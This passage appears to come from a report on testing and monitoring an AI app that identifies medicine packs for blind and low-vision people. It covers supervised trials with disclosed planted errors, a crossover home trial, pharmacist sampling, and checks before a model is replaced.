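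In a supervised test, participants identify harmless packs in a laboratory or their own kitchen, with a researcher present. In about one task in ten, the researchers make the app give a plausible wrong answer, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. They tell participants beforehand that some answers will be wrong, but not which ones, and reveal the errors at the end. For every task, they record the photograph, the app's answer, and what the participant believed and did.

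If the app has a reliability cue, the team should leave it out of half the tasks. They can then check whether participants notice more of the planted errors with the cue, and whether they also reject more correct answers.

In the home trial, each person spends four weeks using only their usual methods and four weeks using the app as well, in random order. The team sends new harmless packs every week, because people quickly learn which of their own boxes is which and would carry that knowledge into the second period. Before finding out whether they are right, participants say what each pack is and what dose they would take.

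They also use the app for their own medicines. Before taking anything based on its answer, they send a photograph to a pharmacist and record what they intend to do. The pharmacist corrects any mistake before it can cause harm. People may be less careful when they know someone will check, so their recorded plans could contain more mistakes than in ordinary use. But if the pharmacist checks in both periods, this affects both, so the comparison should still be fair.

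The main result is the number of intended mistakes per 100 decisions in each period. The team also records how long each decision took and how often people asked someone else for help. An app that slightly reduces mistakes might not be worth using if it doubles the time, while an app that leaves the number of mistakes unchanged might still be worth using if it lets people manage without asking a neighbour.

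Before release, the safety group compares the results with limits the company published before it saw any data. If the app exceeds the limit for dangerous errors, the company could release a version that finds and names the pack but connects the user to a pharmacist for the dose. The company publishes the error rates for each kind of pack, the participants' ages and levels of sight, and how many dropped out. The summary has to work with a screen reader.

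**Monitoring.** The company can't rely on complaints, because users miss many errors that sound plausible. Each month, pharmacists check a random sample of readings from people who have agreed to share them. If one reading in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 500 has about a 39 per cent chance of including one, so the company has to combine several months of results for the same version of the app.

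Before replacing the model, the company runs the new one on the stored photographs and keeps the old one if dangerous errors increase. It also collects new photographs regularly, because packaging changes over time and developers may start to tune the app to the old set. If the new model affects the camera guidance or the wording, a small group of blind and low-vision people repeats the supervised test.

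The company also contacts people who stop using the app. They may have found it too slow, lost trust in it after an error, or no longer need it. If the company closes the service, it should give users enough notice to find another safe way to identify their medicines.
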